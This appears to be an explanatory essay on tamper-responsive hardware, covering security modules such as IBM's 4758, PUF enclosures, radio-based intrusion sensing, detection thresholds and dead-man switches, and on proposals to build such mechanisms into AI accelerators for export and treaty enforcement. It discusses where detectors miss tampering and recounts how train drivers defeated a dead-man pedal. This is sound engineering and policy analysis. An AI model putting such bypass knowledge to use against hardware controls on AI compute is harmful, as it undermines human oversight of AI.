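# Tamper-responsive shutdown in hardware and the incentive to conceal tampering

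## Tamper resistance, evidence, detection and response

Tamper-responsive hardware senses physical interference and reacts by itself, usually by erasing the secrets it holds and sometimes by permanently disabling itself. Banks have relied on it for decades. The early security modules that protected customers' PINs were small computers in strong metal cases. The memory that held the bank's secret encryption keys drew its power through switches on the lid, so opening the lid cut the power and erased the keys. According to *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), maintenance crews opened the lid whenever they changed the batteries, and bank staff then had to reload the keys.

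A thief who opened such a box found an empty memory. But if a device shuts down whenever it senses tampering, attackers have a reason to keep it from sensing anything, so automatic shutdown may lead to attacks that are harder to notice. Several recent proposals would put this kind of mechanism into the chips that train and run AI, so it matters whether this concern is right.

### Four terms

Tampering means unauthorised physical or electrical interference with a device. Weingart (1999), in *Physical Security Attacks & Defenses*, a set of slides from an IBM research laboratory, sorted the defences into resistance, evidence, detection and response. Much of the writing on AI policy groups all four under the term "tamper-proof". Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, objects to treating tamper-proofness as a property a device either has or lacks.

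Tamper resistance is construction that makes tampering difficult. The example in Weingart's survey *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (2000) is a cash machine with an inch of mild steel around a cash box that is itself an inch thick. The steel slows an attacker but does not alert the owner. If a device is only tamper resistant, its owner may discover a break-in late, or never if the attacker leaves little trace.

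Tamper evidence is construction that makes tampering leave traces an inspector can find later, such as paint that bleeds a second colour when scratched. The paint does not stop the attacker, who may have taken the secrets long before anyone sees the mark. Tamper evidence also works only if someone inspects the device, which is why Weingart insists on a policy of regular audits.

With tamper detection, the device itself senses that tampering is under way or has happened. The usual example is a tamper mesh, a dense pattern of monitored conductors around the device that changes electrically when something pierces or moves it. An attacker has to defeat a mesh on the first attempt, whereas tamper evidence such as bleeding paint gives them until the next inspection to hide the damage.

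Tamper response is what the device does automatically once it detects tampering. Detection without a response protects very little, because a sensor that only writes to a log leaves the keys in place. Thales' manual page *Tamper Events* describes a security module now on the market that halts when someone opens its chassis. It also takes itself out of service if the customer has enabled the "Decommission on Tamper" policy. Weingart notes that a milder response, such as sounding an alarm, may be enough where people are on hand, while erasure suits isolated devices that can't count on anyone coming. This erasure, called zeroization, wipes keys and other secrets so quickly and thoroughly that nobody can recover them.

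The US Defense Department, which uses such measures to protect the technology in its weapons, defines a response in *What Is Anti Tamper* as "an action or a penalty taken upon a detection event". Erasing a key penalizes the thief by removing what they came for, but destroying the device may penalize someone else.

Designers usually combine these defences. Weingart suggests putting a layer of tamper evidence on top of a layer of tamper response, so that a routine audit can catch an attack that takes several days before the attacker finishes it. The American standards institute NIST (2009) also combines them in a draft revision of its standard for cryptographic modules, which sets four levels of protection. Level 1 requires only production-grade parts. Level 2 adds tamper evidence in the form of seals, coatings or pick-resistant locks. At level 3 the module may also need circuitry that erases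 its unencrypted secrets when someone opens a cover or door. At level 4 the module needs a complete envelope that has a high probability of detecting penetration from any direction, and it must erase those secrets immediately when that happens. NIST describes level 4 modules as useful in places with no physical protection.

### Keys, attestation and the machines that hold them

A cryptographic key is a number that determines what an encryption or signing procedure produces. Signing uses a pair of keys: a private key that makes signatures and a matching public key that anyone can use to check them but not to make them. Anyone with a copy of the private key can sign as its owner.

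Copying is the main problem because, as Weingart observes, a thief can take information without physically removing it. A bank notices an empty vault the next morning, but it may not notice a copied key for years because the original is still there and still works. A device that destroys the key before anyone can read it is appealing because it prevents this copying.

NIST's glossary entry *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* describes a hardware security module as a physical device that safeguards keys and does cryptographic processing. The module keeps its keys inside a protected boundary and computes with them there, while other machines send it work and get back results. An AI accelerator, by contrast, is a chip specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known kind is the data-centre GPU. The largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of accelerators at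 once.

Accelerators have nevertheless begun to carry keys, mainly for attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its own identity and state that others can check remotely. Ansari describes how this works on Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU. Nvidia fuses keys into the chip during manufacturing. When the chip starts up, it checks the signature on its firmware, the low-level software that runs it. It can then issue a signed report on its condition, and a protected environment on an ordinary processor verifies the report.

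The report is trustworthy only if the key that signs it is secret. Someone who had extracted the key could sign a false report, and the recipient could not tell it from a true one. A chip that erases its key when it senses tampering cannot sign anything afterwards, so the recipient stops receiving reports and at least has a reason to ask questions.

### Who attacks, and who pays for the shutdown

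In the ordinary banking case an intruder attacks a device whose owner wants it protected. Suppose the response works and the keys vanish. The thief has wasted an evening. The bank has lost the use of the module until its custodians reload the keys, which they can do because the bank keeps the components in separate safes under separate departments. So the loss falls on the owner, who didn't do anything wrong, but it is a modest loss and the owner accepted it by choosing this kind of device. (It does follow that someone who merely wants to annoy the bank can do so by setting off the response on purpose.)

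When a device enforces a rule on its owner, however, the owner may be the attacker. Familiar commercial examples are pay-TV cards that open only the channels a household has paid for and chips that make printers reject cheap ink. Anderson writes of "business models that make their customers the enemy". The customer owns the product, keeps it at home, can work on it in private for as long as they like, and gains something by defeating it. A company or government would be in the same position if a chip enforced an export condition or a treaty limit on how much computing a country may do.

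When the attacker is the chip's owner, a shutdown harms the attacker. The owner may lose an expensive chip, or at least the chip's ability to prove anything about itself, and no custodian will supply new keys. This should deter tampering more than erasing a stolen device's memory deters a thief. It also gives the owner more to lose from a careless attempt. Both kinds of attacker prefer secrecy, since a bank that knows a key has been stolen will replace it. But an owner trying to escape a rule generally wants the chip to keep working for years with the rule disabled, while everyone else believes the chip is untouched.

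How hard owners try to defeat tamper resistance depends on what they stand to gain, as the history of smartcards shows. Anderson recalls that the cards in mobile phones faced no capable, motivated opponents, because an owner who broke his own card could only charge calls to his own account. That changed with satellite television in 1993, when *Star Trek*, which viewers across Europe had been picking up from British satellites, became available only in encrypted form. Viewers in Germany could not buy a legal subscription, so many keen engineering students started looking for weaknesses. Anderson and Kuhn (1996) reported in *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note* that attackers were breaking smartcards routinely.

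Intruders and owners aren't always clearly distinct. Banks bought separate hardware for PINs partly to protect against their own employees. Chaum (1979), in *Computer Systems Established, Maintained, and Trusted by Mutually Suspicious Groups*, also used banking as his example. He argued that organisations which distrust one another could build and repair a computer they would all trust, provided they could agree on a workable design. The others would see whoever houses the machine as a possible attacker. Two states checking each other's AI chips would be in a similar position.

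### Why AI chips came into it

Export controls on advanced chips take effect at the point of sale and have little effect afterwards. In 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers these controls, asked the public for technical ways to stop controlled chips from working together in the large numbers needed to train powerful models. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, interpret the request as an admission that the existing controls are too imprecise to separate legitimate uses from dangerous ones.

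Treaty proposals would require the hardware to do more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a Prover, which must show that it is keeping an agreement, and a Verifier, which checks. The Prover's chips could sign certificates showing which code and data produced a given model. They could also block forbidden work, even in a data centre the Prover had never declared. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes building a cap on total computation into the chip, which might also deactivate itself if tampered with. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing the accelerator in an enclosure. Tampering with the enclosure would wipe the private key that signs the chip's claims and, optionally, disable the chip permanently.

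None of this works if the owner can alter the chip unnoticed. Anderson remarks that if a computer can't resist physical tampering, the attacker can just change the software, and the rule is software or close to it. The signed certificates would then be worse than useless, because the Verifier would still trust them. Reuel and colleagues say explicitly that checks on what a chip is computing assume nobody has interfered with the hardware.

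Current accelerators don't justify the assumption. Ansari quotes a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Nvidia designed those features for clouds in which many customers share machines. Ansari rates hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. He also cites an estimate that on-chip metering, a closely related technology, would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to matter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also acknowledges major technical challenges.

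### From codebooks to security modules

Tamper response for AI hardware doesn't exist yet, so most knowledge of tamper response comes from older machines. Anderson traces the idea back to codes that people destroyed by hand. Navies weighted their codebooks so that a crew facing capture could throw them overboard and they would sink. British ministers' aides carried state papers in boxes lined with lead for the same reason. Russian one-time pads, which were sheets of random key for a single message, came on material that burned furiously. One American wartime cipher machine had self-destruct charges.

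All of these methods needed someone to act in time, and an enemy who attacked by surprise often captured the keys. Designers tried to remove that need by making the machine respond on its own. Some mechanical cipher machines lost their key settings when anyone opened the case, and early electronic machines worked the same way. The response now depended on the machine detecting the intrusion.

Engineers also gave more thought to protecting keys in transit after members of the Walker family were found to have sold US Navy key material to the Russians for more than 20 years. The goal, in a phrase Anderson reports, was "to reduce the street value of key material to zero". Designers could use a device from which the key was hard to extract, or a container that showed when someone had accessed its contents. The container would make a stolen key less valuable because an owner who knew the key was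 compromised would change it.

Banks took up the idea in the 1970s, when Mikhail Atalla proposed a black box to manage PINs. The modules with lid switches followed, and makers added more sensors as they learned that attackers could get in without opening the lid. The most troublesome attacker was the maintenance engineer, who had a legitimate reason to open the case and would return for later visits. By about 2000, the better products kept batteries and other serviceable parts outside the sealed core that held the keys, so routine maintenance no longer required opening it.

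IBM's 4758, the leading commercial module of the early 2000s, was the first product on the open market to reach level 4, the top grade of the US standard. Anderson and his students put a lot of effort into attacking it between 2000 and 2005 and never worked out how to defeat the hardware. They did find exploitable flaws in the banking software that most customers ran on it, which no sensor in the case could have protected against. This is a strong result for physical protection, though it comes from one university team and one product, and an early sign that attackers turn to the software when the case is too hard to break. The 4758 shouldn't be taken as typical of the market. Anderson reckons that a banker shopping for modules probably has no idea how wide the gap is between level 3 and level 4, and he expects vendors to keep spending only what certification requires.

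## How a security module detects tampering and erases its keys

Manufacturers rarely publish how their modules detect an intrusion, but in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, IBM engineers Smith and Weingart (1998) explain in some detail how the 4758 does it and why they designed it that way. IBM began selling the 4758 in August 1997 as a plug-in card for an ordinary computer, with its own processor, memory and encryption circuits inside a sealed package. The card had to protect its secrets in places where the people around it might attack it. Smith and Weingart doubted that any affordable seal or hard case would keep such attackers out, so they used tough materials mainly to make an intrusion clumsy enough for the card to detect.

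In a 1973 lecture, Boak said that even the best safes withstand an expert's brute force for only several minutes. Götte and Scheuermann (2022) cite him in *Can't Touch This* and conclude that a device facing a capable opponent with plenty of time has to be able to destroy its own secrets.

### Wrapping the board

The 4758's tamper mesh consists of grids of conductors on flexible sheets, which IBM wrapped around the package. A circuit inside monitors the conductors for breaks, short circuits and changes in conductivity. Damage that neither severs a conductor nor pushes two together may still change the conductivity.

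The module has several stacked grids, and the circuit also detects contact between layers. An attacker who gets through the outermost grid has to repeat the same difficult work on the next one, while the first may still be active. If the attacker had an independent one-in-ten chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through three would be one in a thousand. The attacker's real odds are probably better, because getting through one layer teaches them something about the next.

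IBM then embedded the wrapped package in potting, a filler that sets hard. The conductors are non-metallic and resemble the potting physically and chemically, which makes them hard to find and makes it nearly impossible to get through the potting without disturbing them. A thin flexible cable comes out between the folds, because an ordinary connector would have left an opening in the mesh. A grounded shield around the whole package keeps out electrical interference and reduces the signals that an eavesdropper could pick up.

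A package like this is hard to cool. Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues (2001) report in *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* that heat limited how fast the components inside could run.

### Erasing the keys in time

Once the circuit detects an intrusion, the card may have very little time to erase its secrets. The 4758 keeps them in static memory, which holds its contents only while it has power. A small battery supplies that power when the host computer is off. To erase the secrets, the circuit switches the memory's power connection to ground. It also isolates the memory's data, address and control lines, because current leaking in through them could preserve the contents. Then it holds the rest of the card in reset, which stops the card from working.

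The processor plays no part in this. Smith and Weingart did not want erasure to depend on a processor that might be failing or might stop before overwriting the memory. Dyer and colleagues also judged a software response too slow and too unreliable.

The detection circuit runs on the same battery as the memory, so the card can detect tampering in a warehouse as well as in a running server. An attacker can't disarm it by removing the battery, because the memory would lose its secrets without power.

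The battery-backed memory is small, and most of what the card stores is in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. Unprotected secrets would not be safe in flash because, as Dyer and colleagues point out, no tamper-responding hardware can guarantee that it will have enough power left to erase it. The 4758 therefore encrypts sensitive data before writing it to flash and keeps the key in the battery-backed memory. Erasing that one key makes all the encrypted data unreadable.

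The program code in flash survives the tamper response. Dyer and colleagues note that a card that has erased its secrets might still run the same application but could not authenticate itself, because the tamper response erases the battery-backed memory that holds its private key. The card generates its key pair internally during manufacture and exports only the public key, for which a certification authority signs a certificate. Each card generates its own secrets, so an attacker who broke one card would learn nothing about the keys in the others.

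Cutting the power erases static memory only under normal conditions, so several of the card's sensors detect abnormal ones. A cold enough memory chip retains its data even with its power connection grounded, and the card must erase its secrets before it gets that cold. Ionising radiation can also make the memory retain its data, and it may disrupt the protective circuit. Other sensors guard against conditions that could make the processor misbehave and skip a security check.

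| Condition | Risk | What the 4758 does |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature below a preset level | Memory keeps its contents without power | Erases its secrets |
| Significant ionising radiation | Memory keeps its contents; circuits may fail | Erases its secrets |
| Temperature above the operating limit | Processor may make errors | Holds the processor in reset |
| Temperature above the storage limit | Possible damage to the processor | Erases its secrets |
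| Supply voltage below the operating level | Processor may make errors | Holds the processor in reset |
| Supply voltage above the specified limit | Correct operation no longer guaranteed | Erases its secrets |
| Irregular clock signal from outside | Processor may make errors | Relies on clocks generated inside |

The card can't treat low voltage as tampering, because the supply passes through low voltage every time someone switches the computer off. Instead, it waits in reset until the voltage recovers. High voltage has no such routine cause, so the card erases its keys. The card's software also periodically inverts the stored data, because a memory cell that holds the same value for years can retain an imprint of it.

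IBM armed each card as the last step of manufacture, so that nobody could alter it unnoticed on the way to the customer. From then on, every card had to stay within the safe temperature range, including during shipping and storage. Smith and Weingart describe this as a choice between easy distribution and security, and say they chose security. They also acknowledge that "no provably tamper-proof system exists" and that physical security remains a race between defender and attacker.

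### What a level 4 certificate covers

FIPS 140 is the American standard for cryptographic modules. A level 4 module must have a complete envelope. It must also either erase its secrets when sensors detect temperature or voltage outside the normal range, or pass tests showing that such conditions don't compromise it. The laboratory assesses other areas besides physical security, and the overall level is the lowest rating in any graded area, so an excellent case can't make up for poor key management. Each certificate applies to an exact combination of hardware and firmware.

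Level 4 was defined some time before any product met it. When Smith and Weingart revised their paper in October 1998, no device had met it, and an independent laboratory was still testing the 4758.

The top two levels differ greatly in practice. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch et al., 2021) compares two certified products using their public documents. Amazon's key-management module, certified at level 3 for physical security, has a hard metal enclosure with a removable cover and a switch that triggers erasure, the same idea as the lid switch on the early bank modules. The IBM 4767, which is descended from the 4758 and certified at level 4, has a mesh around the electronics as well as voltage and temperature sensors.

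FIPS 140-3 has been replacing FIPS 140-2, and its first certificates date from December 2022. NIST allowed FIPS 140-2 modules in new systems until 21 September 2026, after which all certificates under the old version are due to move to a historical list. This affects IBM's recent cards. NIST's *Certificate #4558* rates the IBM 4770 at level 4 under FIPS 140-2, with a sunset date of 21 September 2026, and IBM states in the card's security policy that it meets level 4 in every applicable area. The entry *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* on sec-certs, a site that collects certification records, gives the same level and sunset date for the previous card. The 4767 had already moved to the historical list, according to NIST's *Certificate #3164*.

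Agencies equipping new systems therefore have to look for certificates under FIPS 140-3. Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification* announces one such certificate. The change is administrative and doesn't affect whether a module's mesh can detect a drill.

Researchers have sometimes defeated tamper-protected products, but Staat and colleagues knew of no published successful attack on a state-of-the-art security module. They also observe that manufacturers still tend to keep their designs secret and that little about attacks becomes public, so the lack of published attacks is encouraging but weaker evidence of security than it might appear.

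### Enclosures that are the key

The 4758 needs its battery at all times. Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, argue that designers should try harder to do without one. A battery adds weight, makes the module less robust, rules out long storage and complicates shipping.

Their more fundamental objection is that a monitoring circuit running on a small battery can draw only a little power, which they argue is incompatible with sensitive measurement. Götte and Scheuermann calculate that on a mesh ten centimetres square, interference confined to a patch five millimetres square might change the total resistance by about 0.25 per cent. The circuit has to detect that change while ordinary temperature shifts are also altering the resistance. Obermaier and Immler do grant that battery-backed monitoring has one attractive feature, instant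 detection and response.

They favour enclosures based on a physical unclonable function (PUF), which derives a key from measured manufacturing variation in an object, in this case the enclosure itself. Each time the device starts, a circuit inside measures this variation, computes a key from the measurements, and uses it to decrypt all the other keys. The device never stores this first key, so while the power is off there is nothing to erase and no need for a battery to power tamper detection. Cutting the enclosure open changes the measurements, so the circuit can no longer compute the correct key the next time the device starts.

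Several groups of German researchers have built such enclosures. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) describes B-TREPID, an envelope measuring 18.5 by 9 centimetres and about 0.3 millimetres thick. It has two layers of sixteen copper electrodes, separated by an insulating film. The electrodes are 0.1 millimetres wide and 0.1 millimetres apart. Where electrodes in the two layers cross, they act as tiny capacitors. Their absolute values depend partly on variations that affect the whole envelope, so the circuit compares capacitors with one another and produces 128 differences.

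Those differences contain an estimated maximum of 560 bits of entropy, a measure of how hard they are to guess. Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities. A drill hole 0.3 millimetres across destroys two electrodes and removes 80 of the 560 bits.

Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, made a cover from standard flexible circuit board, a material already in wide commercial production. The cover protects the top or bottom of a circuit board and doesn't wrap around it. They gathered statistics on 115 covers and subjected the design to physical attacks and environmental tests. They aimed for security comparable to level 3, one step below what IBM's battery-backed cards have achieved.

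A working product needs more than an envelope, so *FORTRESS* (Garb, Obermaier and colleagues, 2021) combines the envelope with a sensor chip and a key-management system. It also covers the device's life after manufacture, including shipping and the generation of new keys. The chip is about five millimetres square and takes many measurements in parallel, but it is less accurate than the larger circuit it replaces. In 2022 the technology had not yet been deployed commercially.

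The hardest problem with these enclosures is that their measurements vary, but every bit of a cryptographic key must be the same each time. Electrical noise changes the measurements slightly, and temperature changes them more. The usual solution is an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can repair a limited number of errors.

At the factory, the device measures its enclosure as a string of values *X*. It picks a random secret, encodes it with redundancy as a codeword *C*, and stores *W*, the difference between *C* and *X*. At every later start, the device measures again and gets *X′*, which is close to *X* but not identical. Combining *W* with *X′* gives back *C*, with errors wherever *X′* differs from *X*. The code can correct a limited number of errors and recover the secret. If there are too many, the device gets a wrong secret, fails to decrypt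 its other keys and triggers an alarm.

But drilling also causes errors, and a code strong enough to correct errors from heat may correct those too. Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues measured both effects on the flexible-circuit cover. Heating between 0 and 60 °C increased the spread of the readings by 207 measurement steps, while a drilling attack increased it by 787. The researchers designed a code to exploit this difference. In simulation, it corrected errors from noise and temperature but left an attacker who had drilled through the enclosure with about 100 bits of the 306-bit secret still to guess, which is not feasible.

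This result applies to holes of roughly 0.25 to 0.3 millimetres. Error-correcting codes cannot protect against smaller holes, which need other countermeasures. One commercial module, according to its security policy, treats only temperatures outside −20 to 100 °C as tampering, so an enclosure for it would also have to work at temperatures well above the 60 °C in these measurements.

A PUF does not remove the need for fast erasure either, because a running device holds its decrypted keys in working memory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers how to protect AI accelerators, estimates that deriving a key from a PUF might take seconds, whereas active sensing can respond in closer to milliseconds. It suggests combining the two. Such a device would still need to monitor itself while running, but it could be stored without power for years.

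### Radio waves inside a whole machine

Meshes and PUF enclosures protect a card or a circuit board. Extending either to a whole server is difficult because the enclosure must cover a large, awkward shape without gaps, and technicians sometimes need to open the server. Staat and colleagues tried radio waves instead. They placed two antennas inside a metal case and measured how a signal travelled between them at 500 frequencies from 2 to 9 gigahertz. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so moving a cable or inserting a probe changes the pattern at the receiver. The system compares each new measurement with a reference taken when the machine was known to be intact.

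The researchers tested the system by having a robot lower metal needles through small holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres deep. Detection is much harder in a running server, where fans turn and processors heat up and cool down. There the researchers inserted a needle one millimetre thick to a depth of 40 millimetres, and repeated the test for ten days while the processor load alternated between zero and full.

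Some frequencies fluctuated too much in normal operation to be useful. The system identified the worst 30 per cent during a short set-up phase and ignored them afterwards. With the alarm set so that normal operation never triggered it, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, depending on when the researchers checked. Radio chips costing less than five dollars detected it at 90 to 108.

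These are good results for such a simple arrangement, but the 117 positions were all in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The robot could reach 170 positions, and the researchers left out most of the others after finding that the radio signal there was weak. More antennas might help. The tests also used only metal needles, and the measuring equipment was outside the case. A real system would need that equipment inside the case, along with a battery, because it would have to treat any loss of power as a possible attack.

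This method makes servicing easier than a mesh does, because nobody can reseal a mesh after opening it. A technician can open the case, replace a part, close the case and record a new reference.

### Setting the threshold

All of these detectors have to decide how much change is too much. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, write each radio measurement as a sum of four parts:

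measurement = reference + ordinary drift + effect of tampering + noise

The detector computes the distance *d* between the measurement and the reference, and raises an alarm if *d* exceeds a threshold *T*. It can't measure the four parts separately, so it raises a false alarm when drift and noise alone push *d* above *T*, and misses tampering that leaves *d* below *T*. Raising *T* reduces false alarms but increases misses. In a PUF enclosure, the strength of the error-correcting code serves as *T*.

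Shaygan Tabar and colleagues measured how severe this trade-off can be. They tested a needle 0.3 millimetres thick at 250 positions in a desktop computer, using a narrow band of radio frequencies, first with a cooling fan off and then with it on. The case also contained a panel of 64 small reflectors that could be switched individually to change how the waves bounced around. The table shows results for random reflector settings and for a setting chosen to cancel out the fan's effect.

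| Reflectors | Threshold set with | Fan during test | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fan off | Off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | Fan off | On | 83% | 7% |
| Random | Fan on | On | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned to cancel the fan | Fan off | On | 2% | 20% |
| Tuned to cancel the fan | Fan on | On | 0% | 23% |

With the reflectors set randomly, turning on one fan made the detector useless at either threshold. It raised an alarm on most measurements of an untouched computer at the old threshold and missed more than three quarters of the needles at the new one. Tuning the reflectors restored the detector to roughly its performance with the fan off. It still missed about one needle in five, partly because the narrow band gave it much less information. With a band 350 times as wide, the same apparatus missed none of the needles when the fan was not a factor.

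A false-alarm rate of two per cent is too high because it applies to each measurement, and a detector makes a great many of them. A detector that checks four times a second, about as fast as the laboratory instrument used by Staat and colleagues could take a reading, makes roughly 345,000 checks a day. Even with a false-alarm rate of one in a million per check, the device would erase its keys about once every three days. Staat and colleagues warn that setting the threshold too low can cause needless shutdowns and even permanently disable devices. A device that cannot undo its response therefore needs a false-alarm rate very close to zero, so its designer will tend to set the threshold high and accept that the device will miss more tampering.

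Frequent checking reduces misses less than one would expect, even though an intruder who needs ten minutes inside the case would face thousands of checks. In the ten-day server test, how strongly the needle showed up depended on its position, and the differences between positions stayed stable over time. If the first check misses a needle because it is in a poorly covered spot, the thousandth will probably miss it too. Anyone who learned where those spots were could use them repeatedly, so the average detection rate is a poor guide to a well-informed attacker's chances.

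### Making tampering easier to distinguish

Designers can avoid much of this trade-off if they find a measurement in which tampering looks very different from everyday disturbance. The reflector panel does this by reducing the disturbance. It can also make the system harder to predict. The original radio system assumed that attackers could not predict how their own interference would change the signal, but a determined attacker might learn this by building a copy of the machine. A copy is much less useful if the detector keeps changing the reflector settings and the settings stay secret. In tests of simulated attempts to mask the needle, the miss rate fell below 10 per cent at the frequencies where the reflectors had the most effect.

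Götte and Scheuermann make tampering more conspicuous by spinning the mesh. The computer stays still while a cage of ordinary circuit boards rotates around it at about 1,000 revolutions per minute. The boards form a coarse, cheap mesh that would offer modest protection if it stood still. To work on it, an attacker has to stop it or rotate with it, and no human could rotate with it because the acceleration ten centimetres from the axis is around 100 times gravity.

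An accelerometer on the rotating part detects any attempt to slow it. Acceleration equals *ω*²*r*, where *ω* is the speed of rotation and *r* the distance from the axis, so halving the speed cuts the reading to a quarter. Ordinary vibration changes the reading far less, and even the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan produced ground accelerations of only about 0.3 g. The alarm threshold can therefore lie far from the readings that either vibration or an attack would produce. Götte and Scheuermann consider false alarms from vibration unlikely as long as simple dampers absorb sharp knocks.

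The mesh still needs its own threshold, though, and the design has drawbacks. The motor might use ten watts, so a large laptop battery would run it for about ten hours, and a 48-hour courier delivery would take five to ten such batteries. The bearings also wear out. But technicians can stop the machine and repair it, and air can flow through gaps in the mesh, which makes cooling much easier than in a sealed package. Götte and Scheuermann built a prototype to test the main engineering problems. They judge the security comparable to that of commercial modules, but the prototype has a weak point at the shaft, which a product would have to protect.

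Götte and Scheuermann have since returned to stationary meshes. In *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (2026), they send a very short electrical pulse into the mesh and time the echoes. Each mesh returns its own pattern of echoes, and damage adds a new echo, as Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026) explains. Measuring resistance gives a single number for a whole conductor, so a small local change is easy to miss. An echo's arrival time, by contrast, depends on where along the conductor the change occurred.

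Their circuit resolves differences of less than 200 trillionths of a second, about the time a signal takes to travel three centimetres on a circuit board. This is 25 times better than previous work, and the components cost less than ten euros. The mesh can be a standard printed circuit board, whereas commercial modules use specially manufactured materials. In the researchers' tests, a simple classifier detected several types of advanced attack without missing any. For a module that erases its keys on detection, the rate of false alarms after years of heat, vibration and ageing matters as much as the detection rate.

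## Dead-man switches and expiring licences

The detectors described so far act when they sense something, such as a broken conductor or a sudden drop in temperature. A dead-man switch stops a machine when an expected signal fails to arrive. A device keeps running if its tamper detector misses an intruder, but a dead-man switch doesn't need to detect the intruder, because the machine stops unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. The IBM 4758 works partly this way, since its memory loses its secrets when the battery stops supplying power.

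The main attraction of a dead-man switch for AI chips is that it works at a distance. A regulator can't count on being able to send a stolen chip a command to turn off. According to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), no "off" signal can reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. A chip that needs regular permission to run would stop anyway, without anyone having to find it.

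The drawback is that a dead-man switch can't distinguish between the reasons permission fails to arrive. A smuggler may have moved the chip, a network card may have failed, or a digger may have cut a cable. A tamper detector has a measurement to compare with a threshold, whereas a dead-man switch has only the time since the last signal. Its designer can choose how long the machine waits and what it does then, but can't limit the response to particular causes.

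### The driver's pedal at Waterfall

Railways use dead-man switches in case a driver collapses. On 31 January 2003, a passenger train from Sydney to Port Kembla overturned on a curve near Waterfall, in New South Wales (NSW), killing the driver and six passengers. The train was travelling at about 117 km/h, and the speed limit on the curve was 60 km/h. NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, the official safety investigation, found that the driver had very probably become incapacitated soon after leaving the station, with the train at full power. A separate inquiry concluded that he had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest, according to NSW State Archives' *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident*.

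The train had a dead-man system for this situation. To keep the brakes off, the driver had to hold a handle in a twisted position or keep one or both feet on a pedal. The pedal had to stay in a central position, and too little or too much pressure would cut the power and apply the emergency brakes. Investigators tested the system after the accident and found it worked correctly.

The pedal hadn't stopped the train because the dead weight of the driver's legs was enough to hold it in place. He weighed about 118 kg. Investigators put police volunteers of the same height and weight in a simulator, had them act unconscious, and found that the legs of a person over 110 kg could hold the pedal without any effort. Nobody had specified a minimum force for release. Measurements on this train and five others help to explain the simulator result. Pushing the pedal into position took 84 to 96 newtons,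 but it stayed there until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, so legs too light to push it into position could still hold it there.

The railway had known about the problem for 14 years. In November 1988, the year these trains entered service, an instructor reported that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal. The manufacturer could not reproduce this at first, but accepted in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kg. Risk assessments followed, but nobody fixed the problem. Routine maintenance did not test for it. Every 90 days an engineer pressed the pedal until an indicator light came on, but the light also came on when a volunteer feigned unconsciousness with both feet on the pedal.

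The Special Commission ruled out deliberate conduct by the driver, but other drivers had been defeating the pedal on purpose. Some told investigators that colleagues wedged the stick of a red signal flag between the desk and the pedal. Investigators found wear marks that fitted such a stick in the train's rear car, and similar marks in all 29 other cars they picked at random. In eight cars someone had added a gum-like substance, apparently to stop the stick slipping. Witnesses also described elastic bands and bags hung on the handle. Maintenance staff may have made some of the marks, though the investigators thought drivers were more likely to have made them. The marks can't show how often anyone did this, but finding them in every car sampled is strong evidence that the practice was widespread.

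These drivers presumably did not want to crash. Some had complained of strain injuries from the controls, which may partly explain why they bypassed the switch. They could supply the signal by other means, so they did not need to cut a wire or hide any damage. Someone trying to get past a tamper detector has to keep it from sensing anything, whereas someone trying to get past a dead-man switch has to keep the signal arriving and may not have to alter the mechanism.

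The pedal was easy to defeat because it required only steady pressure, which a stick can provide as well as a foot. Some other trains in the state had vigilance controls, which apply the brakes unless the driver performs certain tasks or acknowledges a warning in time, which a stick can't do. A study for the Special Commission concluded that a vigilance control of the kind fitted to one of those fleets would have prevented the accident.

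A vigilance control would have had little time to spare, because the train overturned about 70 seconds after the driver applied full power. Only the most advanced vigilance controls could complete their waiting and warning periods and apply the brakes in less than 60 seconds. The investigators noted that a train could get into danger faster than that, so they did not regard vigilance control as a completely reliable substitute for the pedal. Designers of licences for AI chips also need a signal that is hard to fake and a wait short enough to prevent harm.

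### Licences that a chip has to renew

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware is valid and up to date, and then that the chip has a current operating licence. The licence is a signed, expiring permission that the chip needs to keep working at full speed. If either check failed, the module would block the chip.

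The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, and could decline if, for example, the owner had acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement or was refusing a legally required check. The firmware requirement also means that owners have to install fixes for any flaws found in the licensing code to keep using their chips.

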